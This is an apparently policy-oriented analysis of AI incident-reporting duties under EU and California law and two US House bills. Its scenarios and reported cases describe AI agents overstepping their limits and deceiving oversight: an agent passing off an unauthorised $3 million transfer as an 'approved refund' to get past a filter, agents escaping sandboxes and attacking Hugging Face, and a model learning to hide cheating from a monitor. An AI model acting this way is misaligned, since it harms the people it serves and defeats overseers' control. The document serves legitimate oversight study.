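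The European rules for high-risk systems go further. Article 72 requires a provider to gather data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life, including data on how it interacts with other AI systems where relevant. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A deployer that cannot reach the provider must take over the provider's duty to report. The law firm Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance sets out separate obligations for deployers and providers.

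These articles provide a legal route for information to pass from where the harm occurs to the company that can correct the fault. However, the duties cover only high-risk systems, and most will not apply before December 2027.

The Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models, suggests ways to monitor a released model, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and logging techniques that protect privacy. Signatories must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and make it easier for customers and others to report incidents. These last two methods work even where the developer has no logs, though they find only incidents that somebody else has noticed.

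### Copies, altered versions and added software

SB 1047 used the term "covered model derivatives" for unmodified copies of a model, copies altered without further training, some copies with further training (fine-tuning), and copies combined with other software. An agent that a customer builds on a model usually belongs to the last group.

Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Fine-tuning with less computing power was meant to produce a derivative of the original, but the drafters attached the $10 million condition to derivatives too. Under a literal reading, if someone spent $50,000 on fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards, the result was neither a new covered model nor, unless combined with other software, a derivative. A court would probably have tried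 to correct this drafting error, because otherwise the cheapest way of making a model dangerous would have fallen outside the definition.

The reporting duty was narrower than the definition. It covered only incidents affecting the covered model itself or derivatives "controlled by the developer", and the bill did not define control. A developer plainly controls a copy on its own servers, even if a customer has built an agent around it, and does not control a copy that a stranger has downloaded. Control is less clear when a model runs in a bank's private part of a cloud service, where the developer can end the licence but cannot see or stop individual sessions. If thieves took the weights, the developer would have had to report the theft but probably not what the stolen copy did afterwards.

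SB 53 has no such limit. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models" (text as reproduced by CounselStack). "Its" could mean the models the company trained or only those it still runs. The first reading is more natural, because the statute defines deployment to include letting others copy and modify a model, so the Legislature expected copies to leave the developer's control. If a downloaded copy escapes its user's control and injures someone, the developer may have to report the injury after discovering it.

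The law does not specify how much someone else can change a model before it stops being the original developer's. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, that threshold is 10^26, so nearly every altered copy would remain a version of the original.

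SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose an agent sends one correct payment instruction, and a fault in the customer's own program repeats it 40,000 times. The program caused the loss, so the exclusion probably applies. To rely on it, the developer may need to examine the customer's code, which it usually has no right to see. The exclusion does not affect the separate category for injuries caused by loss of control.

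### One transfer in four settings

Suppose a property manager builds an agent on a frontier model to pay suppliers' invoices. Although nobody told it to invest anything, the agent sends $3 million of tenants' deposits to an investment account abroad, and the bank cannot recover the money. The agent gets past a safety filter that blocks large transfers no manager has approved by describing this one as an approved refund.

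Nobody is injured and the loss is far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could make the event reportable in California. In the EU the loss probably counts as serious harm to property, which the developer would have to report under Article 55(1)(c). An agent that pays invoices is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 26 would not require the property manager to tell anyone.

The table compares four settings. The setting for the developer's own use assumes that the agent works in the developer's finance department and moves the company's payroll. In both hosted settings, the model and the safety filter run on the developer's servers. The last column assumes that the model is on the European market and carries systemic risk.

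| Setting | Who learns first | What reaches the developer | Report in California | Report in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own use | The developer's monitor or finance staff | Instructions, the agent's reasoning, the filter's records and the bank statement | Only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably |
| Hosted interface with logs | The property manager | Instructions, outputs and the request to make the transfer | The same condition, once the developer knows the approval was false | Probably, once it learns of the loss |
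| Hosted interface, no retention | The property manager | The customer's complaint and any alert from the filter | Unlikely, because the developer may never learn of the deception | Probably, once it learns of the loss |
| Open weights | The property manager | Nothing, unless someone contacts the developer or publishes the facts | No, because the agent deceived the customer's filter | Probably, if it learns of the loss and which model was involved |

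If the developer keeps logs, it has a record of the words "approved refund", but they look ordinary, and the developer would need the property manager's records to see that they are false. The manager finds the money missing on Monday, calls the bank and a lawyer, and perhaps writes to the developer on Wednesday. If the manager checked the deposit account only every three months, the log might be deleted before the manager noticed the loss. In 2025, for example, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring records on business customers for up to 30 days by default.

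A contract that bars data retention usually stops the developer from storing instructions and outputs, but the developer can still run an automated filter on each request as it passes through. In this case the agent deceived the filter, which raised no alert. The developer learns from the complaint that money is missing, which is enough for a European report, but it does not learn that its model deceived the filter. It can ask for the customer's records, although a customer who is planning to sue may not provide them.

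If the model has open weights, the filter belongs to the property manager. A manager that bought the agent from a software company may not know which model was involved, and no American state law requires either of them to tell the developer what happened. Even if the developer learned everything the agent did, the conduct would not be an incident under California law, because the deception category covers only deception "against the frontier developer".

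### How well developers detect misconduct

In March 2025, OpenAI published an experiment in which one model monitored another for two ways of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, but 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. A developer that hosts a model can usually read this reasoning, but its customers often cannot. This advantage may not last, because when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

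Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms if real incidents are rare. Suppose a developer hosts 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 10 involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of the misconduct and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary sessions will flag nine or ten real cases and about 10,000 ordinary sessions each day, so staff would have to read roughly a thousand alerts to find one real case.

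Anthropic's experience in 2025 suggests what a host with logs can do. In mid-September it noticed suspicious use of its Claude models. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It concluded that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers had disguised their requests as defensive security testing, so no single request revealed the operation.

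Developers can also be slow to detect incidents involving models they run themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI took 12 days from its agents' first contact with the internet to connect them with the attack on Hugging Face, although it noticed the escape in September within minutes.

These cases do not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the companies missed.

### The objection from developers of open models

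In the debate over SB 1047, supporters of open-weight models objected that the original developer should not be responsible for what others do with an altered copy. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that no developer can predict every possible use of its model. Monitoring those uses is even harder, because the developer receives no data from a downloaded model, and whoever runs it can delete any monitoring program that came with it. A strict duty to monitor every copy would therefore, in practice, prohibit developers from publishing weights.

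Defenders of a reporting duty can reply that it covers only facts the developer learns, so a developer doesn't have to report a transfer on a stranger's computer if it never hears about the transfer. This reply was even stronger for SB 1047, because its reporting duty excluded copies outside the developer's control.

It does not answer the whole objection. SB 1047 also required reasonable care to ensure that the actions of derivatives could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to them, and this duty extended to copies outside the developer's control. The words "to the extent reasonably possible" would have protected an open developer from having to do the impossible, but the developer could not have known in advance how much tracing a court would expect. SB 53 has no tracing duty, but complaints can still create work. If 500 people a year blame a model for some harm and each complaint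 takes five hours to check, the developer needs 2,500 hours of work, which is more than one full-time employee can do in a year. A large company can easily afford that, but a small one may struggle, particularly as it has no logs to check the complaints against.

Accepting this reply also means accepting that the state will seldom hear from developers about incidents with open models. A company could reduce its reporting duties by publishing its model's weights, although few would give up the revenue from hosting for that reason alone. Cloud companies that host open models for paying customers could report some of these incidents, because they can keep records of use. SB 1047's duties for operators of large computing clusters included identifying customers who used enough capacity to train a covered model, but not reporting incidents.

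### The cost to privacy

The sessions in which an agent could do the most harm often contain the most sensitive information, such as patients' records, legal advice and account details. Human reviewers who checked every alarm in the earlier example would read 10,000 innocent sessions a day. Thieves may also steal stored logs, and courts may demand them. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted evidence for a copyright case.

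Customers who refuse retention are therefore not necessarily hiding anything, and a law that overrode their contracts might push hospitals and banks towards open models, whose use the developer cannot monitor. Narrower monitoring would raise fewer false alarms. If the developer checked only agents that can move money or control equipment, and these made up 2 per cent of sessions, the same monitor would raise about 200 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. But this narrower check would miss an agent that acquired such powers without permission, which may be the most dangerous case.

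Another option is to leave the logs with the customer and require their disclosure only after an incident. In the property manager's case, those logs would show the false approval without giving the developer access to every earlier payment. But logs disclosed afterwards would not help anyone stop the transfer, so early warning still depends on an automated check while the agent is working. Such a check can discard ordinary sessions immediately and keep only those it flags, which seems a reasonable compromise where an agent could cause serious harm.

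### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, by which it meant a model getting past another organisation's security and exposing its confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

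The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents this as extending the law to models still in training. SB 53 already covers those models, so the new element would be the duty to monitor them. That duty would weaken a developer's incentive not to look for incidents in the setting where it can see most. But the request did not mention models that customers run, so it would not help with the property manager's agent. It also would not have made the Hugging Face breach clearly reportable. A developer could detect such a breach through the required monitoring and still conclude, under the existing definition, that it had nothing to report to the state.

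The monitoring OpenAI described would be expensive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own security improvements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could become a regulatory "moat" that protects established companies from smaller rivals, but that the rules' protections may be needed anyway. Legislators could reduce the effect on competition by applying the duty only to large developers, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks, but the duty would then miss small companies, whose models can escape from a test just as easily.

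The Legislature appears not to have acted on the request, which came ten days before the session ended. Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* lists no amendment to SB 53 among the important AI bills that passed, and the 15-day reporting period was still in place in November.

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that legislators held a hearing on SB 53 on 27 October and promised a package of bills.

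The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further than OpenAI's request. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), calls for independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment, and for wider incident reporting. The recommendations would also shorten the reporting period to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The proposed verification may matter more, because a shorter period does not help if the developer never discovers the incident. However, periodic tests of a model would still not show what a particular customer's agent did on a given occasion.

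These were still only recommendations at the end of November. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation after he takes office in January.

### Reports from the public, customers and employees

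SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Outsiders sometimes notice first, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. But a victim may not know that an AI model was involved, or which one. The state's form must include the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a victim who has seen only a bank statement cannot say whether an agent deceived its developer.

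The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. This lets it ignore frivolous complaints, but it could also miss serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. A sensible rule would have the office pass credible public reports to the developer, which would then know of the allegation and may have the logs to check it. The statute provides for sending reports to other public bodies but does not mention sending them to developers.

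Customers are better placed than the public to report incidents, because they know what they told the agent to do and what it did. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, including embarrassment, fear of lawsuits and their own part in the failure. American experience with medical devices suggests that voluntary reporting is a weak substitute for a legal duty. In 1986 the federal government's audit office estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1 per cent of device problems to the regulator. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals to report deaths that devices may have caused. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on customers using high-risk AI, while in the American states a developer has to rely on its contracts with customers to obtain reports.

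Employees can reveal an incident that the company knows about and has not reported. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee is protected when reporting a suspected violation of SB 53 to the authorities, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Only "covered employees", whose work includes managing the risk of such incidents, are protected when they warn of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The institute thinks this group could include most safety staff, but the wording is unclear.

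Its analysis also finds that contractors have no whistleblower protection under SB 53, although frontier companies often use them to test models. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for other violations of the law, though an employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes part of the weakness in these protections to late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees.

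Even with stronger protection, employees can generally report only what their company can see. Nobody at the developer would know about the property manager's transfer if the model ran on the manager's own computers. An employee could disclose that the company decided not to monitor its customers' agents, but under SB 53 that decision is a violation only if the company promised such monitoring in its framework or made misleading statements about it.

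## Near misses, capabilities and other ways to draw the line

Better monitoring helps the authorities only if the law requires developers to report what they find. The state laws usually require them to report stolen weights or an escaped agent only once somebody is injured. Two bills written for the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 would remove the injury condition.

### The FRONTIER Act

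The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the four categories of the state definition but removes the injury requirement from two of them. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights and "loss of control of such model" are critical safety incidents even without injury. The other two categories, harm from a catastrophic risk and deception of the developer, are almost unchanged. A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, starting when it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

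The developer would also have to warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The states have the same rule, but the bill would extend it to a theft of model weights that has not yet hurt anyone.

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act would penalise small frontier developers as well as large ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million.

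Neither the bill nor the sponsors' summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defines "loss of control". This matters more than it does in the states, where the injury requirement excludes most doubtful cases. If a hospital's agent sets a pump wrongly while working alone but does not harm the patient, the incident is not reportable in California, whatever "loss of control" means. Under the bill, whether it is reportable depends entirely on what the term means. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, evidently thought it covered escapes from a test. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, she called the OpenAI breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". A court might give her remark some weight, but it would not help decide whether an agent that keeps working for four seconds after a stop command counts as a loss of control.

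The clause on weights is clearer but very broad. An engineer who borrows a colleague's password to open a file of model weights has gained unauthorised access. If the developer of an open-weight model forbids users to remove its safety training, anyone who does so has arguably made an unauthorised modification. People routinely do this to popular open models, and the developer could have to report each case it learns of.

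### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a longer list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make these things reportable:

- behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting to" escape oversight, mislead its evaluators or operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have;
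- unauthorised access to weights, an attempted theft with "a credible prospect" of success, or a model "autonomously attempting to exfiltrate model weights";
- capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations", or that could do the same for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can greatly speed up or automate AI research;
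- certain near misses;
- anything else that the Secretary of Commerce adds by regulation.

The developer would have seven days to report to the Secretary once it "knows, or reasonably believes" that one of these has occurred, and less time if serious harm is imminent or continuing. It would supplement the report as it learned more. The duty would cover only models that the Secretary had designated, and the Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set the thresholds for designation.

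The capability clauses apply even when nothing has gone wrong. If a developer finds in a planned test that its new model can break into industrial control systems at a dangerous scale, the finding is reportable even though the model did what the testers asked. California's drafters considered a similar category for SB 53 and dropped it.

The behaviour clause settles some of the hard cases from the state laws. It covers the agent that falsified its developer's log, without anyone having to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It also covers an agent that deceives a customer, because the model's "operators" can be people outside the developer. Its exception for evaluations is much narrower than California's. A developer can use it only if the test alone elicited the behaviour, the model is not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what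 the model would do in deployment.

The wording on self-exfiltration is less precise. It ends by referring to transfers "outside of a testing environment", which could mean either that the attempt must happen outside a test or that the agent must be trying to move the weights out of one. Only the second reading covers an agent in a test that tries to send its weights to a public server, though the developer might have to report that attempt anyway under the behaviour clause.

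Moran's bill also protects a developer that reports. Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, and no government could base regulation or enforcement on it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still act on the report to prevent harm, and a victim could still sue using evidence obtained independently. These protections resemble those in CIRCIA, the federal law on cyber incidents, and would remove one of a developer's main reasons to stay silent. The penalty for a violation would be up to $2 million a day.

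### Where the bills stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July and the House referred it to two committees the same day, but nothing further had happened by early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

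The definition may still change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version's full text had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Judging by its text, Moran's bill is less advanced, since the version dated 23 June still has blanks for the bill number and the committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Both proposals will lapse if Congress does not enact them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members can reintroduce them.

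Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which takes a very different approach. Developers would have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would therefore not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that breach. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for a bill is closer to the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the events she wants developers to report include loss of control over agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards.

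### Hazards and near misses

In a 2024 paper on terminology, the OECD used the term "AI hazard" for events that have not yet harmed anyone. It defined a hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident.

A hazard is broader than a near miss. If a company leaves its weights on an unprotected server, that is already a hazard. It becomes a near miss if a thief starts downloading the weights but the connection fails before the download finishes. The word "plausibly" in the OECD definition also sets a low threshold, since almost any agent with access to a bank account could plausibly lose someone's money. The OECD wrote the definition so that governments could collect comparable data, and it would be too broad as a trigger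 for penalties.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, covers what a report contains. Its 29 criteria include the harm, the people affected, the economic sector, the data, the model and the task. Some are optional, so a company can file before it knows everything. The framework is not binding and does not determine when a report is due. But if California and the European Commission both used it, officials could tell much more easily that two reports described the same fault.

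Moran's near-miss clause is far narrower than the OECD's idea of a hazard. It applies if one of the other listed events was "reasonably likely to occur", would have posed a serious risk, and did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill gives a user's lack of capability or intent as an example of such a circumstance.

Suppose a faulty update switches off the filter that stops a model from helping with nerve agents. Engineers restore it after a weekend in which 40,000 people used the model and none asked for that help. If one user in 10 million would have asked, the chance of such a request that weekend was about 0.4 per cent. That is hardly "reasonably likely", even though the case looks like the clause's own example of luck. A developer could rely on that figure and not report a complete failure of its most important safeguard.

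The clause also leaves out cases in which one of the developer's safeguards worked. An agent might defeat three controls before the fourth stops it. Safety engineers would want to study that case, because only one control was left. Moran's behaviour clause would usually cover it as an attempt, but if three filters failed to stop a human attacker, that might not be reportable.

### Reporting what would change the authorities' view

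After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena proposed a different basis for reporting. They think a developer should report the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Their candidates are information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, or reveals a safety or security failure. Loss of control and deception would be sufficient but not necessary grounds for requiring a report.

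Arnold and Llerena would give an agency narrow power to make rules about which events developers must report, partly because an event that is alarming one year may be well understood the next. Periodic reports could cover less urgent events. If a full report would distract staff from containing the problem, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later. They also want officials to have investigative powers, since nobody can list in advance every question a serious event will raise.

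This principle comes closer to the purpose of reporting than any list of behaviours, but it would make a poor legal test by itself. A developer cannot know what officials already believe, especially when other companies' reports are confidential. Requiring reports only of "unexpected" behaviour also favours pessimistic companies, because one that expected its agents to escape would not have to report it when they did. The agency would have to write rules that turn the principle into something a company could apply. Until it did, a developer penalised for not reporting could make a strong case that it lacked fair notice.

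### Would the reports swamp the agency?

The main objection to dropping the harm requirement is that companies would have to report every sandbox escape, and agents do find flaws in sandboxes that let them out. If ten companies each reported 80 incidents a year, about as many as OpenAI reportedly disclosed to California's investigators, the agency would receive 800 reports a year, or about 15 a week.

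On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence.

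The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received roughly 100,000 reports a year in recent years. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports before the FAA, which can punish pilots, sees them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, though not after an accident or a crime. Analysts read every report but study only some in depth, and they send alerts about problems such as confusing charts and runway markings. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how common a problem is.

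Aviation is an imperfect comparison for AI. A pilot can report one flight in a page or two, whereas the logs of a single group of agents can take experts days to read. An AI developer also has more to lose than a pilot, and the FRONTIER Act's text on incident reports contains no comparable promise of leniency. Moran's rule against using reports as evidence is closer to aviation practice.

American rules on automated vehicles are a closer match, because the duty falls on companies. In June 2021 the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Crashes of self-driving vehicles had to be reported even if the damage was minor. By mid-May 2022 companies had reported 130 crashes of self-driving vehicles, 108 of them without injuries, and 392 crashes of cars with driver-assistance systems. The combined total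 of around 50 a month did not overwhelm the regulator.

A rule that required reports only of crashes causing injury would not have revealed the pattern of minor collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo because its cars had been hitting gates, chains and parked vehicles at low speed. A year later Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because of the collisions with barriers, which had injured nobody.

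The reports had weaknesses that would recur with AI. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes, but its cars sent the company data automatically, and many rivals' cars did not. NHTSA therefore warned against comparing manufacturers by their totals. Companies can also leave facts out. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports did not mention the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty.

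These examples suggest that an agency with a modest staff could handle a report for every escape. They give less reason to think it could handle a report for every attempt, which Moran's behaviour clause seems to require. Agents often try to open a folder, are denied permission and move on. If that happened in one session in 100,000, a developer that hosts 10 million sessions a day would have to report 100 attempts a day, or 36,500 a year. NHTSA let companies report less serious crashes monthly, and in 2025 it stopped requiring reports of self-driving crashes whose only harm was less than $1,000 of damage. An AI agency could likewise accept totals for blocked attempts and ask for separate reports only of attempts that succeed.

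### How lists grow old

Critics can also object that a list of behaviours describes the failures its drafters have already seen, but the general wording of Moran's list covered a new kind of event quite well. His text is dated less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had yet described hundreds of agents using a message board to organise an attack, and the bill refers throughout to "a model". But the agents plainly tried to obtain unauthorised access to systems, which is on the list. The exception for evaluations would not have protected OpenAI, since one of the two models was already in production.

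The capability clauses are likely to develop the opposite problem over time and cover too much. Once one model can break into a well-defended company, its successors probably can too, and each developer would report the same capability with every release. Officials would soon learn little from those reports. The Secretary could add to Moran's list but not remove anything from it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary require more information in each report and reduce the number of companies covered by raising the thresholds for computing power and money. In the July text, the Under Secretary cannot use those rule-making powers to change the four categories.

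Agencies can keep a definition current by rule, but they write rules slowly. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, and the reporting rule it requires was still not final in November 2026. A law that left the whole definition to an agency could go unused for several generations of models. A safer law would include a short list of incident categories, effective immediately, and let the agency add and remove categories later.

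### Five designs

The table compares five ways to write the duty. The two bills mix several of them.

| Design | Clarity | Early warning | Burden | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold (most of SB 53; the EU's Article 3(49)) | Good for injuries, poor where the cause is disputed | Poor | Low | A developer can dispute that its model caused the harm |
| Behaviour list (FRONTIER Act; Moran's first clause) | Fair, if the terms have definitions | Good | High if attempts count | A developer can monitor less, or call the behaviour a malfunction |
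| Capability evidence (Moran's bill) | Fair where there is an agreed test | Best, since nothing has yet gone wrong | Moderate, but repetitive | A developer can skip the test or run it badly |
| Open standard with agency rules (Arnold and Llerena) | Poor until the rules exist | Potentially good | Adjustable | A developer can claim that it saw nothing surprising |
| Short notice, then a full report | Depends on the trigger | Good if the trigger is early | Low at first | A developer can send an empty notice and delay the rest |

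Capability evidence has the most troublesome weakness because, unlike an injury to a worker, it exists only if someone tests for it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do fewer or worse ones. A capability clause therefore needs a separate duty to test.

The two-stage design sets what a report contains and when it is due, so it still needs one of the other triggers to determine which events are reportable. But it makes a broad trigger affordable. In the earlier example of the falsified log, a report cost $300,000, and the company had a financial reason to make one only if the chance that the event was reportable exceeded 60 per cent. Suppose instead that a first notice costs $20,000, and officials ask for the full report, at a further $280,000, in one case out of ten.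 The expected cost of reporting falls to $48,000, and the company has a financial reason to report whenever that chance exceeds about 10 per cent.

### One escape under each design

Suppose a developer tests how well an agent writes software. The agent works in a sandbox that should have no internet access, and its instructions say so. It discovers that a proxy server (a program that passes on network traffic) is misconfigured and uses it to download a public manual. It then finishes the task and mentions the manual in its summary. The agent causes no harm and doesn't hide what it did. An engineer reads the summary two days later and fixes the proxy.

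Under a harm threshold, the incident would not have to be reported in California or under Article 3(49). The proxy might then stay open at other companies until an agent used it to do something worse.

A law that lists reportable behaviours probably covers the escape. Moran's bill would give the developer seven days to report it, because the agent obtained access that its instructions forbade and the test was not designed to elicit this. The FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours if the escape counted as loss of control. Houchin's remark supports calling it that, but the developer could reply that it was able to stop the agent at any moment and hadn't looked.

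The download most clearly fails a test based on evidence of dangerous capabilities, because the agent used an open proxy, which takes little skill. The download could have been evidence of a dangerous cyber capability if the agent had instead got out by finding and exploiting a previously unknown flaw in well-tested software.

Under an open standard, the answer depends on what the agency already knows. Its rules might require a prompt report of the first escape through this kind of proxy and let companies include later ones in a quarterly summary. A developer could easily follow such a rule, but only if the agency had told it that others had already reported the fault.

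If the law required a short notice first, the engineer could write a paragraph giving the date, the name of the proxy software and confirmation that the gap was closed. One such notice would probably not justify a full report. If three companies sent similar notices about the same software within a month, an official would have good reason to ask all of them for details and to warn its other users.
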